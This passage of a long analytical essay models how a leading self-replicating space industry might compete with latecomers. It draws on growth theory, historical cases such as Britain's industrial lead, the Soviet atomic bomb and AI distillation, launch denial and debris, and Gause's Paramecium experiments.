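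Specialised industry is also easier to disrupt. If the Moon's only chip laboratory failed, every site would have to stop expanding when its stocks ran out. A closed replicator with a hundred sites would be set back by only 1% if it lost one. Stockpiles would help somewhat, but an industry of 100,000 tonnes would need to stockpile 28,000 tonnes of imported parts to get through three more doublings without deliveries. If it was already at the import limit, it would have to grow more slowly to build up that stock.

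Trade might continue even after every region could manage without it. Metals, water and carbon are more plentiful in some parts of the solar system than in others, and Metzger and colleagues expect factories to specialise accordingly. Losing that trade would raise costs but would not stop growth.

### Who has the bargaining power

When a fast-growing industry needs parts from a slower one, the supplier's bargaining power depends mainly on whether the buyer can get them elsewhere. A sole chipmaker that provided 4% of the mass of new lunar machinery could demand far more than 4% of the machinery's value, since the machinery would be nearly useless without chips. If several chipmakers competed, the buyer could keep most of the gain.

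Forethought's Davidson gives a similar example in which American AI systems teach German workers to build advanced robots in German factories. A single American AI company could charge a monopoly price and take most of the profit, but if several companies competed, most of it might stay in Germany. The robots would be in Germany either way, so the country with the most industry would not necessarily earn the most from it.

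Growing faster can weaken the buyer's position. If a cut-off stopped an industry from expanding for the two years it needed to develop its own chips, the industry would miss a fourfold expansion at one doubling a year, or a nearly 17-million-fold expansion at one doubling a month. The supplier would lose a customer, which would hurt it much less unless it relied on lunar exports.

But the supplier's power ends when the buyer reaches full closure. A supplier that expected this might do better to accept part-ownership of the new factories instead of cash, because its stake would keep growing after the buyer stopped needing its parts.

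### Breaking away from trading partners

Davidson discusses the objection that one country could not outgrow the rest of the world because no country makes everything it needs. If the United States stopped trading, for example, it might have to rediscover everything ASML has learned before it could make more chips.

Davidson replies that a leader might accept a temporary loss. If a country with more than half of world output stopped trading, and output everywhere fell to a third of its previous level, the country would still have the same share. Output would then recover in about 19 months if it doubled every year, or 11 days if it doubled every week.

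The leader might not have to stop trading. Since it could manage without a deal, it could negotiate one that let it keep outgrowing the others. Or it could separate gradually, replacing foreign suppliers one at a time while still buying from the rest. Its output would then keep rising, though more slowly than with full trade. Davidson finds gradual separation especially plausible and is not convinced by the objection.

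The first version of this reply depends on everyone losing about equally. If a leader with 60% of world output lost two-thirds of its output while the others lost only half of theirs, its share would drop to 50%. A leader that bought its most important parts from abroad could easily lose more than its suppliers. Rapid growth also doesn't help until the missing industry exists. If learning to make advanced chips took five years however fast the rest of the economy could grow, the rivals would have five years to catch up.

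Gradual separation is the stronger version because it avoids the sudden loss, but it gives suppliers time to notice. They could raise prices or stop deliveries while the leader still needed them, or start making the leader's products themselves. The leader would be safest replacing the hardest imports first, but those are likely to take the longest.

### What trade and closure do to shares

Trade spreads growth across partners when each needs something from the other. Suppose a lunar industry could double every year, while its supplier on Earth doubles every three years. With full closure, the lunar industry would grow 4,096-fold in 12 years and the supplier 16-fold, so the ratio of their sizes would rise 256-fold. If imports already limited the lunar industry's growth, and deliveries grew in step with the supplier's economy, both would eventually grow at the same rate and the ratio would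 level off.

Dependence on imports also weakens a head start when two rivals import the same parts. If both double every year and one starts a year early, the leader keeps 67% of the installed industry. But if imported parts make up 4% of new mass and each rival can import only 10,000 tonnes a year, the leader's share falls to about 53% by its twentieth year. This would not hold if the leader owned the only supplier, since it could refuse to sell to its rival.

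Reaching full closure first may therefore matter more than landing first. Suppose a leader has to import 4% of its new mass under the same limit, and a rival starts five years later with a design that needs no imports. Both seeds weigh 100 tonnes and double every year. When the rival starts, the leader is 32 times as large, and it keeps that ratio until nearly 12 years after its own start. The import limit then makes the leader's growth linear, and the rival overtakes it about 19 and a half years after the leader's start. If the closed seed had to be heavier and doubled every 18 months, the rival would need several more years, but it would still overtake the leader unless the leader reached full closure first.

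## What growth theory says about convergence and divergence

Rival space industries have no history to study, so this section draws on the growth of countries. Economists have two main reasons to expect convergence, the tendency of poorer economies to grow faster than richer ones. Additional capital produces more where capital is scarce, and copying a technology is easier than inventing it. Full automation would remove the first advantage, but latecomers would still benefit from copying.

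### Why scarce capital grows faster

In 1956 the economist Robert Solow published a model in which output depends on capital (machines and buildings) and labour. A common version is

Y = K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

where Y is output, K is capital and L is labour. Doubling both inputs doubles output, but doubling capital alone raises it by only 26%, because the same workers have to run twice as many machines. Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, gives the example of hammers, which lose value when there aren't enough hands to use them.

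Capital grows when saving exceeds wear:

dK/dt = sY − δK

Here s is the fraction of output saved and δ is the fraction of capital that wears out each year.

Suppose two countries have equal numbers of workers, save 24% of output and lose 6% of their capital a year. The rich country has eight times as much capital but only twice the output, so each unit of capital produces four times as much in the poor country. If a unit produces 0.25 a year in the rich country, saving only replaces the capital that wears out (0.24 × 0.25 = 0.06), so the rich country doesn't grow. In the poor country a unit produces 1 a year, so capital at first grows by 18% a year. The poor country's output rises from 50% of the rich country's to 81% after 20 years and 95% after 50.

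The poor country catches up fully only because it has the same saving rate and technology as the rich one. A country that saved less would level off at a lower income. Economists therefore distinguish conditional convergence, in which each country approaches an income level set by its own circumstances, from unconditional convergence, in which poor countries catch up on average despite their differences.

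### Growth without workers

If machines can do all the work, output is proportional to capital:

Y = AK

In this "AK model", Trammell and Korinek interpret A as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Capital grows at the rate sA − δ, which doesn't depend on K, so a small industry grows no faster than a large one and Solow's reason for convergence doesn't apply.

Switching to automation would also widen existing gaps between countries. The rich country in the example has eight times the poor country's capital but only twice its output, because both have the same number of workers. As machines made workers unimportant, the ratio of outputs would rise from two towards eight and stay near that level. Trammell expects countries' incomes per person to remain roughly proportional to the capital per person they start with.

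Owners could still move capital between countries, for example to avoid taxes. An investor with equal holdings in two countries could do this by putting all new investment into one of them. If capital earned 5% a year, it would take around a decade for the holdings there to become twice as large as those in the other country. Trammell calculates that at a return of 100%, it would take a year. A latecomer with low taxes might therefore attract a lot of industry quickly, though the leader's investors would still own it.

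A shortage of land would bring diminishing returns back. In a version of the model with a fixed amount of land, Trammell and Korinek find that land replaces labour in Solow's equation. But if land earns only 5% of income, capital's share rises from 33% to 95%, and being small gives an industry only a slight advantage. With equal amounts of land, an industry with an eighth of its rival's capital would produce only 11% more per unit of capital, compared with 300% more in the example with workers.

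Even that slight advantage adds up over enough doublings. If both industries reinvested everything and nothing wore out, the leader's eightfold lead would shrink to 2.9-fold by the time the smaller industry had doubled 20 times, and to 1.4-fold after 54 doublings. This assumes that the two keep equal amounts of land. If each took land in proportion to its capital, the ratio would stay at eight.

### Catching up by copying

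Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps proposed a simple model of copying in 1966:

growth rate of the follower's technology = c × (T − A) / A

T is the level of technology at the frontier and A is the follower's level. The number c measures how quickly the follower can absorb new methods, which Nelson and Phelps linked to education. If c is 0.1 per year, a follower at half the frontier's level improves its technology by 10% a year, and one at 80% improves by 2.5%.

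As long as the frontier keeps moving, the follower's technology levels off at a fraction c / (c + γ) of the frontier's, where c is the follower's absorption rate and γ is the frontier's growth rate. With c at 0.1 and a frontier that advances 2% a year, the follower ends up with 83% of the leader's technology. If the frontier doubled every year instead, the follower would end up with only 13%, even though it would be just three years behind. To stay at 83%, it would have to absorb technology about 35 times as fast.

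People disagree about whether absorption would speed up that much. In the comments on Forethought's essay about outgrowing the world, one reader argued that a technology designed by superintelligent AI would be obsolete by the time people had worked out how to copy it. Davidson replied that the other countries would probably have powerful AI too.

Copying technology late sets a replicator back more than an ordinary economy, because a replicator's technology determines how fast it grows. Suppose the leader has reached the limit of technology and doubles every year, while a latecomer of the same size has machines half as productive, so it doubles every two years. If c is 0.1, half of the remaining technological gap closes every seven years, and the leader is 32 times as large by the time the latecomer also doubles every year. If c is 1, half the gap closes every eight months, and the leader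 ends up only 1.4 times as large.

### What happened to poor countries

Robert Barro and Xavier Sala-i-Martin made the best-known estimate of convergence in 1992, by comparing growth with starting income across US states and across countries. They found that poorer states closed about 2% of the income gap with richer states each year, which would halve it in about 35 years. They found a similar speed across countries only after adjusting for differences such as schooling and government policy.

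Without that allowance, the long-run record shows divergence. In "Divergence, Big Time" (1997), Lant Pritchett estimated that the ratio of income per person in the richest countries to that in the poorest grew about fivefold between 1870 and 1990. Few poor countries had usable records for 1870, so Pritchett set a lower limit on their incomes by estimating the least that people could survive on.

Kremer, Willis and You (2021), in *Converging to Convergence*, repeated the test with 25 more years of data, comparing countries' incomes with their growth over the following decade. From 1985 to 1995 incomes diverged by 0.5% a year, but from 2005 to 2015 they converged by 0.7% a year. Growth had sped up in poor countries and slowed in rich ones. The richest quarter of countries grew fastest in the 1980s and slowest afterwards. *(In)stability in the Dynamics of the Cross-Country Distribution of Income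 Per Capita* (2025) also attributes the change since the mid-1990s mainly to high-income countries.

Daron Acemoglu and Carlos Molina soon challenged the result, finding that it depends on leaving out "country fixed effects", which adjust for lasting differences between countries that the data don't measure. Kremer and colleagues replied that these adjustments remove the differences that a study of convergence should examine.

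*The Output Convergence Debate Revisited* (Pesaran and Smith, 2026) offers one explanation for the disagreement. Using data on 157 countries from 1950 to 2019, Pesaran and Smith find that standard comparisons between countries give a convergence speed of only 0.3% to 0.6% a year, and that this method is biased towards zero. When they let each country follow its own long-run path, the estimate rises to about 11% a year. However, this measures how fast a country returns to its own path after a disturbance, and the paths themselves need not come together. They conclude that convergence between countries is very slow.

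Recent evidence is also less encouraging for poor countries. In 2021, Patel, Sandefur and Subramanian announced that poor countries had started to catch up with rich ones. They revisited that claim in *We Were Wrong About Convergence* (2026) and now think the trend has reversed, according to the LessWrong post *Is GDP a kind of factory*. The post also cites the writer David Oks, who thinks the earlier gains came from China's demand for raw materials and ended when that demand slowed. *Beta and Sigma Convergence Across Countries* (Mendez, 2026) still finds some convergence since 2000, but at 0.36% a year, halving the gap would take 190 years.

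### How long new technologies take to arrive

Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn measured the delay in copying more directly in a 2010 study of 15 technologies in 166 countries. They found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, with shorter delays for newer inventions. They estimated that differences in these delays account for at least a quarter of differences in income per person between countries.

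*The staggering welfare consequences of catch up growth*, a Coefficient Giving essay, uses work by Comin and Martí Mestieri on 25 technologies in 139 countries. Poor countries got the internet about six years after rich ones, and personal computers and mobile phones six to eight years after. But the gap between rich and poor countries in how heavily they use a technology once they have it has been widening. For a space industry, the delay until heavy use is probably a better guide than the delay until first adoption, since owning one of a rival's robots is very different from having a factory full of them.

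The essay also models the cause of such delays, with each country automating a task when a machine becomes cheaper than a worker. If machines are ten times as expensive relative to labour in a poor country as in a rich one, and their cost halves every three years, the poor country automates each task about ten years later. In the essay's central scenario, automation takes 15 years in the leading countries and growth under full automation reaches 18% a year. With a ten-year delay, poor countries' average incomes at the end of the modelled period are about a fifth of what they would have been without it.

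Cheap labour would not delay a latecomer in space, since neither side would have local workers to replace. But a six-year delay, about as long as poor countries waited for the internet, would make the leader 64 times as large as the latecomer if both industries doubled every year.

Rasmus Andersen, who commented on a draft of the essay, objected that a fixed delay is too optimistic. Many countries have never fully adopted electricity or computers, so they haven't followed the leaders' path even decades later. Mali's income per person was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today.

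### Britain's temporary lead

Britain had perhaps the clearest head start in economic history, but it gained less from that lead than Davidson's argument about outgrowing the world suggests. Davidson writes that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. The figures in a footnote to Forethought's essay are 1% in 1500 and 8% in 1900, so the rise took four centuries and began long before the first steam engine.

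By standard historical estimates, Britain's share of world output was 2.9% in 1700, 5.2% in 1820 and 9.0% in 1870, so it roughly tripled over a period that includes the industrial revolution. If the ratio of American output to everyone else's rose by the same factor as Britain's did, the US share would go from a quarter to about 53%, barely more than the half that Davidson's argument requires. An eightfold rise would take it to 73%. If the ratio rose only as much as Britain's did between 1820 and 1870, the US share would stay below 40%.

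Britain's share of world output stayed small partly because Britain had few people. In 1870 it had about 2.5% of the world's population, so its 9% share of output meant it produced 3.6 times the world average per person. More machines could not have raised that share much further without more workers or better technology, a limit that an automated industry would not face.

Britain's lead was also short when measured in doublings of output per person. Broadberry, in *British Economic Growth and Development*, puts growth in British output per person at 0.48% a year between 1700 and 1870, a doubling time of 144 years. At that rate, a country following the same path 50 years behind Britain would be only about 21% poorer. Rivals had time to send engineers to Britain, buy its machines and build their own industries before British output per person had doubled twice.

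In 1870 only Australia had higher output per person than Britain, according to the Institute of Economic Affairs (2016). The United States and New Zealand had overtaken Britain by 1913, and Canada, Switzerland and Denmark had by 1950. Works in Progress' *The decline and fall of Britain* reports that American industrial workers were already 50% more productive than British ones in 1870, and twice as productive by the First World War. Annual growth in British output per person fell from about 2% to little more than 1% after 1873, and then to 0.84% before the war.

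Copying only partly explains why others overtook Britain. Broadberry attributes much of the American and German gain to a later shift of workers out of farming. The United States also had far more room to grow. Its population rose from 10 million in 1820 to 98 million in 1913, and its share of world output rose from under 2% to 19%.

Overcoming Bias' *Britain Was Too Small* argues that the industrial revolution belonged to Western Europe as a whole, and that Britain gained little on its neighbours. Historical estimates support only part of this. Western Europe's share of world output rose from 22% in 1700 to 33% in 1870, but Britain's share of Western European output doubled over the same period, from 13% to 27%. Britain's case shows that an economy can gain a lot on its neighbours even if it cannot keep them from following.

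### Applying this history to space

Countries that caught up quickly usually had cheap workers whom new equipment could make much more productive. The Argument's *We may miss the sweatshops* notes that Japan industrialised faster than Britain, South Korea faster than Japan, and China faster still. Each could learn from the countries before it, and a late space industry could likewise learn from the leader. But these countries also relied on selling cheaply made goods to richer countries, which would not help a latecomer in space if the leader's robots worked just as cheaply.

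The United States could overtake Britain because it had its own land, coal and people, and it kept them no matter how far ahead Britain was. A latecomer in space would have no resources reserved for it unless law or force kept the leader out.

Averages across more than a hundred countries are also a poor guide to a contest between two or three determined rivals. Many poor countries have suffered from war or bad government, and few have made matching the leader a national priority. China is probably a better comparison. The New Zealand news site interest.co.nz reports that China's output per person rose from 29.2% of the American level in 2021 to 33.5% in 2026, while India's gains were much slower. But most of the knowledge that countries copied was for sale or openly published, and a leader in space might guard its designs much more closely.

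Even if a latecomer in space converged as quickly as countries have, it might not have enough time to catch up. The table shows how much of the gap between it and the leader, measured in doublings, would close before a 100-tonne seed grew to the mass of the asteroid belt.

| Speed of convergence | Doubling every month (4.5 years) | Doubling every year (54 years) | Doubling every 5 years (270 years) |
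|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year (Barro and Sala-i-Martin) | 9% | 66% | over 99% |
| 0.7% a year (Kremer and colleagues, 2005–15) | 3% | 31% | 85% |
| 0.36% a year (Mendez, since 2000) | 2% | 18% | 62% |

Barro and Sala-i-Martin measured convergence of 2% a year. At that rate, and with one doubling a month, a leader that began three doublings ahead would still be at least 2.7 doublings ahead when the belt was full, with a share of about 87%. Convergence would have to be about eight times as fast for a latecomer to close even half of the gap by then.

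## How latecomers could catch up, and how a leader could stop them

A latecomer in space that closed the gap only as fast as countries have on Earth could easily run out of time. A determined rival might catch up much faster by stealing or buying the leader's design, or by inventing a better one. The leader could respond by guarding its technology or keeping rivals from leaving Earth.

### How long it takes to draw level

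Suppose a leader and a latecomer start with equal seeds, and the latecomer starts D years later but grows faster. The latecomer draws level

s = g₁D / (g₂ − g₁)

years after its own start, where g₁ is the leader's growth rate and g₂ is the latecomer's. For example, if the leader doubles every 12 months (g₁ = 0.693) and the latecomer starts a year later but doubles every nine months (g₂ = 0.924), the latecomer catches up in 0.693 / 0.231 = 3 years. By then both have doubled four times, and each has 1,600 tonnes if the seeds weighed 100.

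Each doubling takes the latecomer three months less than it took the leader, so four doublings make up for a 12-month delay in starting. The table gives the catch-up time for other cases in which the leader doubles every 12 months. It assumes 100-tonne seeds, which can double about 54 times before the asteroid belt is full.

| Head start | Latecomer doubles every 11 months | Every 9 months | Every 6 months |
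|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 11 years | 3 years | 1 year |
| 5 years | The belt fills first | 15 years | 5 years |
| 10 years | The belt fills first | 30 years | 10 years |

A latecomer that starts a year behind can catch up before the belt fills if each of its doublings takes only about a week less than the leader's. Faster doubling also helps a latecomer that doesn't fully catch up. Against a leader that doubles every 12 months, a latecomer that starts five years behind ends up with 3% of the belt if it doubles at the same rate, but about 40% if it doubles every 11 months.

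The formula assumes that the latecomer keeps its advantage. If the leader in the first example copied the nine-month design a year after the latecomer started, the latecomer would have closed only a third of the gap, and the leader would keep 61% of the installed industry.

### Stealing a design or a factory

A replicator's design is information, and a full description of the 1980 NASA seed would fit on a memory card. A latecomer could therefore steal the whole design at once, but would still have to build the first set of machines.

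Capturing a seed could save them that work. Capturing a machine usually teaches little about how to make it. In 1944 several American B-29 bombers landed in the Soviet Union, which kept them and ordered its engineers to copy them. The copy did not fly until May 1947, nearly three years after the first bomber landed, because Soviet industry had to learn to make many of the materials and instruments. But a replicator with full closure would contain the tools and instructions for making all of its own parts, so its captor might only have to switch it on.

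The leader could make this harder by locking the software so that the machines stop working without regular authorisation. A captured seed would also be much less useful if it needed chips that only the leader could supply.

Stealing the leader's technology, even perfectly, doesn't recover lost time. If both sides double every year and the thief gets its first seed five years after the leader started, the leader stays 32 times as large. A thief that instead seized a tenth of the leader's working factories would have a tenth of the total industry, however late it acted.

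### How quickly rivals have copied technology

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. Spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, had passed on details of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb closely followed its design. Historians often estimate that this saved the Soviet programme a year or two. Much of the remaining delay came from having to find uranium and build reactors to make plutonium.

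The Soviet Union then took until the late 1970s to match the number of American warheads, about a decade after the American stockpile had started to shrink. If two space industries both doubled every year, a four-year head start would make one 16 times as large as the other. But the bomb is a better guide to what happens when a rival steals plans than when it captures a replicator, because a captured bomb could not have built a reactor.

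Software has spread faster. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a similar model, R1, four months later. Davidson of Forethought writes that DeepSeek copied and improved on American training techniques, and that OpenAI's announcement alone made models like o1 much easier to reproduce.

Davidson points out that if a company sells access to its AI, rivals in other countries can train their own models on the outputs. This is called distillation. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had seen evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models.

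Distillation lets rivals copy some of an AI model's abilities without stealing anything physical, but it is weak evidence that they could copy factories the same way. A developer can ask a model millions of questions and train a new model on the answers, but a rival can't learn to refine lunar soil by watching finished satellites leave the Moon. The developer also still needs chips to run the new model. A latecomer might copy the AI that runs a leader's factories within months and still need years to build the factories.

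### Why competing suppliers might sell

A latecomer might buy a seed. Suppose five companies can make one, and selling one to a rival country would earn the seller $1 billion but cost each of the five $600 million in future business, or $3 billion in total. A single owner of all five would refuse to sell because it would lose $2 billion overall, but a separate company would sell because it would come out $400 million ahead. If it refused, one of the others might sell first, leaving it with the loss and no income.

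A buyer needs only one complete replicator, because it can then make copies and sell them to others. The first sale could therefore end the suppliers' control of the technology. Suppliers could avoid this by selling replicators that can't make an essential part, such as chips, so that owners would have to keep buying it from them. Sellers of hybrid maize have a similar advantage, because seed saved from the crop yields less and farmers buy new seed every year.

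*Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* points out that a project that hoards its innovations gives up income and might lose to competitors that sell theirs. ("DSA" is short for decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete domination.) Losing that income is a bigger problem for a company that needs the money to expand than for a government that can pay from taxes.

### Whether secrets would leak

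Davidson expects technology to spread widely unless the leader makes a great effort to stop it. AI can design new machines, but building them takes factories, materials and workers, and most of these are outside the United States. American AI companies would therefore earn the most by working with foreign manufacturers, and Davidson expects most manufacturing to happen abroad even if American AI is far ahead. If foreign factories made self-replicating robots, each generation would build the next one nearby, and the robots would stay spread around the world.

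The US government could ban this business, but American companies would lose much of their revenue and perhaps their customers to Chinese competitors. Davidson also thinks it is unrealistic to prevent another country from ever getting a robot or chip it could take apart.

This argument is strongest for industry on Earth. The Moon has no foreign factories or workers, so a company could expand there without a local partner. Its technology would spread mainly through its suppliers on Earth.

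Daniel Kokotajlo disagreed in a reply to Davidson's essay, drawing on his own *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). He thought that once AI systems did the research, there would be no employees to leak secrets and nowhere to place a human spy. He had earlier admitted a big mistake in the 2019 argument but still stood by its section on leaks and spies.

Kokotajlo also argued that people would still copy at human speed. If a leader made progress at 100 times the normal pace, it would make a century's worth of normal progress in the year it took people to copy one of its products. Davidson replied that an engineer with a finished product to study has more information than its inventor had, and saw no reason why AI would speed up invention more than imitation.

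Davidson and Kokotajlo disagreed largely about whether rivals would have comparable AI in time to catch up. Davidson accepted that a rival six months behind might be unable to keep up while AI was improving very quickly. But he expected others to have about equally good AI once progress slowed, and they could then catch up if industry still had years of growth ahead. Kokotajlo thought industry would grow so fast that the leader would already have more than half of the world's useful capacity by then.

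In space industry, how much a head start matters could depend on the doubling time. Suppose a six-month lead in AI becomes a six-month lead in starting a replicator, and both sides then grow equally fast. If they double every year, the leader is about 1.4 times as large as its rival, and the asteroid belt takes another five decades to fill. If they double every month, the leader is 64 times as large, and the belt is full in four and a half years.

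### Overtaking with a better design

A latecomer could catch up by skipping to better machines instead of copying the leader's. In 1993 the economists Elise Brezis, Paul Krugman and Daniel Tsiddon published a model of this "leapfrogging" between countries. The leading country has long experience with an old technology and pays high wages. A new technology is at first less productive than the old one is in experienced hands, so the leader's firms ignore it. A country with low wages and little experience gives up less by switching, so it adopts the new technology. As that country gains experience, the new technology becomes more productive than the old one, and the country overtakes the leader.

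Leapfrogging in the model requires a large difference in wages and a new technology that looks unattractive to experienced producers, makes little use of their old experience, and has a lot of room to improve.

Robots would remove the difference in wages, but differences in experience could still lead a latecomer to adopt a new design before the leader does. Suppose the leader's factories double every 12 months, and factories of a new design would take 15 months to double at first but nine after enough practice. A leader that looked only a year ahead would keep the old design. A latecomer whose factories would take 18 months to double with the old design would grow faster with the new one from the start.

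A single far-sighted owner would be hard to leapfrog. In the model, the benefits of experience spread to every firm in the country, so no firm has enough reason to accept the new technology's poor early performance. An owner of the whole industry would get all of those benefits. It could try the new design in 1% of its factories, which would slow its growth by 1% at most, and switch when the design was ready. Coordination also helps protect a leader against unwanted sales.

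A party can also gain by waiting for a better design. Over 54 doublings, a design that doubles every nine months takes 13.5 years less than one that doubles every 12 months. A party that waited less than 13.5 years for the faster design would therefore fill the belt sooner than if it had started at once with the slower one. It would do better still to start at once and convert its factories to the faster design later, unless they were hard to convert or it could afford only one seed.

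### Export controls and refusing to launch

Export controls work best on things that are hard to make and easy to count, such as advanced chips and the machines that print them. They could slow a rival whose seed needed imported chips, but they would stop working once the rival could make its own.

Davidson thinks a country would have to be unusually well coordinated to block the spread of its technology, because it would have to forbid sales that would make it richer. Many Americans would also object to excluding other democracies from trade. He thinks it more likely that the United States and its allies would extend their existing controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power might also block the spread of technology, using obedient AI systems to run the government and much of the economy. A single company would find it easier than a country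 to avoid sales that helped its rivals.

A leader that controlled most of the world's rockets could also refuse to carry a rival's seed. SpaceX has launched more than 80% of the world's mass to orbit every year since 2023, according to its share prospectus, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *SpaceX has a monopoly — but that’s not a problem* (2026). A shortage of launches can also decide a contest without anyone intending it. Brian Rogers of the launch company Rocket Lab told Payload's *State of the Space Industry 2026* (2026) that launch constraints "can pick winners and losers" when companies have to reach space by a deadline.

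The US government has its own reasons to want more launch suppliers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that relying on one dominant launch company weakens the government's bargaining position and leaves the military exposed to disruptions. Werner (2026), in *SpaceX's Rivals Are Already Filling The Void Left By Falcon 9*, reports that the Pentagon has given $150 million loans to Stoke Space and Rocket Lab to expand their factories and launch sites, which would help them compete with SpaceX. China already has its own rockets, so an American refusal to launch its payloads would not keep it out of space.

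### What launching first is worth

Commenting on Stone's *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, Davidson could not tell whether anything specific to space would add to a first mover's advantage. He and Avi Parrack, a former Forethought researcher, discuss several possible advantages in Forethought's *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* (2026). A first mover could take scarce orbital slots, have more chances to test and improve its equipment, gain experience with robots in space, and build with material that doesn't have to be launched from Earth.

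An orbital slot would be a longer-lasting advantage than improved equipment and robots, which rivals could copy. Material already in space would give the leader a large advantage while rivals were still launching everything from Earth, but that advantage would shrink once they had their own mines.

The podcast also considers whether SpaceX might give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is in regular use. If both sides used all their capacity to launch seeds, the American seed would be 99 times as large as everyone else's combined. That lead is equivalent to 6.6 doublings, or more than six and a half years at one doubling a year. However, a rival with 1% of the capacity could still launch a seed and could make up the difference with a faster design.

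Parrack and Davidson then ask whether the United States could use its lead to lock everyone else out of space. They discuss how rivals might fight back by jamming or hacking American systems, firing lasers from the ground or attacking launch sites. Parrack expects the United States to build the capability but not use it. Parrack and Davidson also ask whether a lead in space could make up for China pulling ahead on Earth, and how these possibilities might shape a bargain between the two countries even if there were never a race.

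### Taking the best places

The Hoover Institution argues that the first country with a lasting presence on the Moon will have outsized power to set the rules, claim the most valuable sites and perhaps keep competitors away from them. McClintock, Langeland and Spirtas are more cautious in *First Mover Typology for the Space Domain*, noting that military planners often use the term "first mover" without defining it and assume that moving first is an advantage.

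In *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?*, Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse (2026) describe a "soft lock-out", in which a leader takes scarce places without force, mainly by filling useful orbits with data centres and occupying the best lunar sites. They estimate that this would add $49 billion to $73 billion to a rival's costs, or about 5% to 7% of a $1 trillion project.

The seed a rival could afford on a fixed budget would then be only 5% to 7% smaller. If its industry doubled every year, that would set it back as much as starting four or five weeks late. The higher cost alone would therefore hardly delay a rival, but good sites might also let the leader grow faster, which would matter more over many doublings.

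### Blocking the way with debris

A leader could try to stop rivals by force. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025) examines whether someone could build an industry in space and then fill the orbits around Earth with debris so that nobody could follow.

Debris may become a serious problem even if nobody intends it to. Collisions can create fragments that cause more collisions, a process called Kessler syndrome. Forethought considers this more likely than not within ten years of an industrial explosion if operators keep breaking disposal rules and the technology for avoiding or removing debris doesn't improve much. Kessler syndrome would make satellites much more expensive to operate, but would barely affect rockets leaving Earth, because they pass through the debris in minutes while satellites stay in it for years. Forethought estimates that, at present, only about one departing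 rocket in two million would have a mission-ending collision.

Deliberately adding debris would be more dangerous, but Forethought doubts that it would close off space except under worst-case assumptions. Rockets could carry better shielding, and the debris would keep falling back to Earth, so the leader would have to keep replacing it. Preparations on that scale would be hard to hide, and other countries could attack the launch sites or send up their own craft before the orbits became impassable. Cargo inspections would make the plan harder still. Stone and colleagues, citing this research, call the strategy ineffective.

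Debris would also block the leader's own supplies from Earth, so only a leader whose space industry had reached full closure, or very nearly, could manage without them. Forethought's *Could Space Debris Block Access to Outer Space?* notes that much better ways of stopping launches may exist, and that armed forces have probably studied them for missile defence.

### Shooting down rockets

Interceptors in orbit could stop a rival's rockets while letting the leader's through. Satellites would carry these small missiles and fire them at a rocket in the few minutes before its engines shut down. Because the satellites keep moving around the Earth, the leader would need many of them to keep a few within range of each launch site at all times.

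Stone and colleagues estimate that a system aimed at today's fixed launch sites would cost $150 billion to $390 billion to set up, or $0.6 trillion to $1.6 trillion over 20 years. The United States could afford this. It is already planning Golden Dome, a missile-defence system with similar capabilities that might cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The political scientist Everett Dolman argued in 2002 that whoever controlled Earth orbit could dominate the planet, but Stone and colleagues know of no earlier estimate of what such a lock-out would cost.

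If a leader paid the set-up cost of a lock-out out of $1 trillion that it would otherwise have invested in space industry, its industry would start 15% to 39% smaller. At one doubling a year, this would set it back by three to nine months. The lock-out would be worth its initial cost if it delayed a rival for longer than that, though the leader would also have to keep paying to maintain it.

The system could greatly delay a rival without stopping every rocket. If it destroyed nine out of ten, the rival would have to launch ten times as much to deliver the same seed. At one doubling a year, that is equivalent to a 3.3-year delay. But a rival that delivered a complete replicator could then expand without further launches, and the leader would have to find and attack its factories in space to stop it.

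Rivals could overwhelm the interceptors by launching many rockets at once, destroy the satellites, or threaten war on Earth. They could also build new launch sites that the cost estimate doesn't cover. Stone and colleagues estimate only about a 5% chance that an early lead in space enables complete domination. They give an 85% chance to a large lead that a well-resourced follower could still make up, and a 10% chance to the balance of power in space reflecting the one on Earth.

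These percentages are judgements, but one reason to think domination is unlikely is how long a lock-out would have to last. A $1 trillion space industry that doubled every year would need almost nine years to match the $400 trillion of productive capital now on Earth, and longer if industry on Earth kept growing. Throughout that time, the leader would have to keep shooting down the rockets of countries that still had most of the world's factories.

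## What ecology says about early arrivals and competing replicators

A leader that can't keep its rivals on Earth will have to share the solar system with them. Ecologists have long studied what happens when two growing populations share one place, and they can repeat their experiments. Microbes are especially useful because they copy themselves from local material, often in less than a day.

### Two species in one tube

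In *The Struggle for Existence*, Gause (1934) describes growing two species of *Paramecium*, single-celled organisms that eat bacteria, in tubes of liquid. Each tube started with 20 individuals of one species or 20 of each. Every day Gause put in fresh liquid containing a fixed amount of bacteria and removed a tenth of the population to count.

In the tubes with the least food, *P. aurelia* could double about every 15 hours and *P. caudatum* about every 21. Grown alone, *P. aurelia* levelled off at a total volume of 105 units and *P. caudatum* at 64. When the two grew together, they were using the whole food supply by the fifth day, with *P. aurelia* at about 65 units and *P. caudatum* at about 25. *P. aurelia* then gradually displaced *P. caudatum* completely.

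If two species depend on the same limited resource and one has any lasting advantage, the other eventually disappears. Ecologists call this competitive exclusion. In Gause's tubes, each daily count removed a tenth of the volume of both species. Both began to grow back, but *P. aurelia* grew faster and took some of the food that *P. caudatum* had been using.

Which species competes better can depend on the conditions. Gause, Nastukova and Alpatov (1934), in *The influence of biologically conditioned media*, found that *P. caudatum* multiplied faster in their experiments, while *P. aurelia* was more resistant to waste products.

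Gause also grew two species of yeast in tubes that received no fresh food. Both grew until the alcohol they produced stopped them, which fixed their shares. Industries in a full asteroid belt would resemble the yeast if owners could always rebuild worn-out machines in the same place, and *Paramecium* if anyone could take over the sites and material of failed machines. Even then, exclusion could be very slow. If 5% of machines failed each year and the latecomer's industry could grow 10% faster than the leader's, the ratio of the latecomer's industry to the leader's would rise by about 0.5% a year and take roughly 140 years to double.

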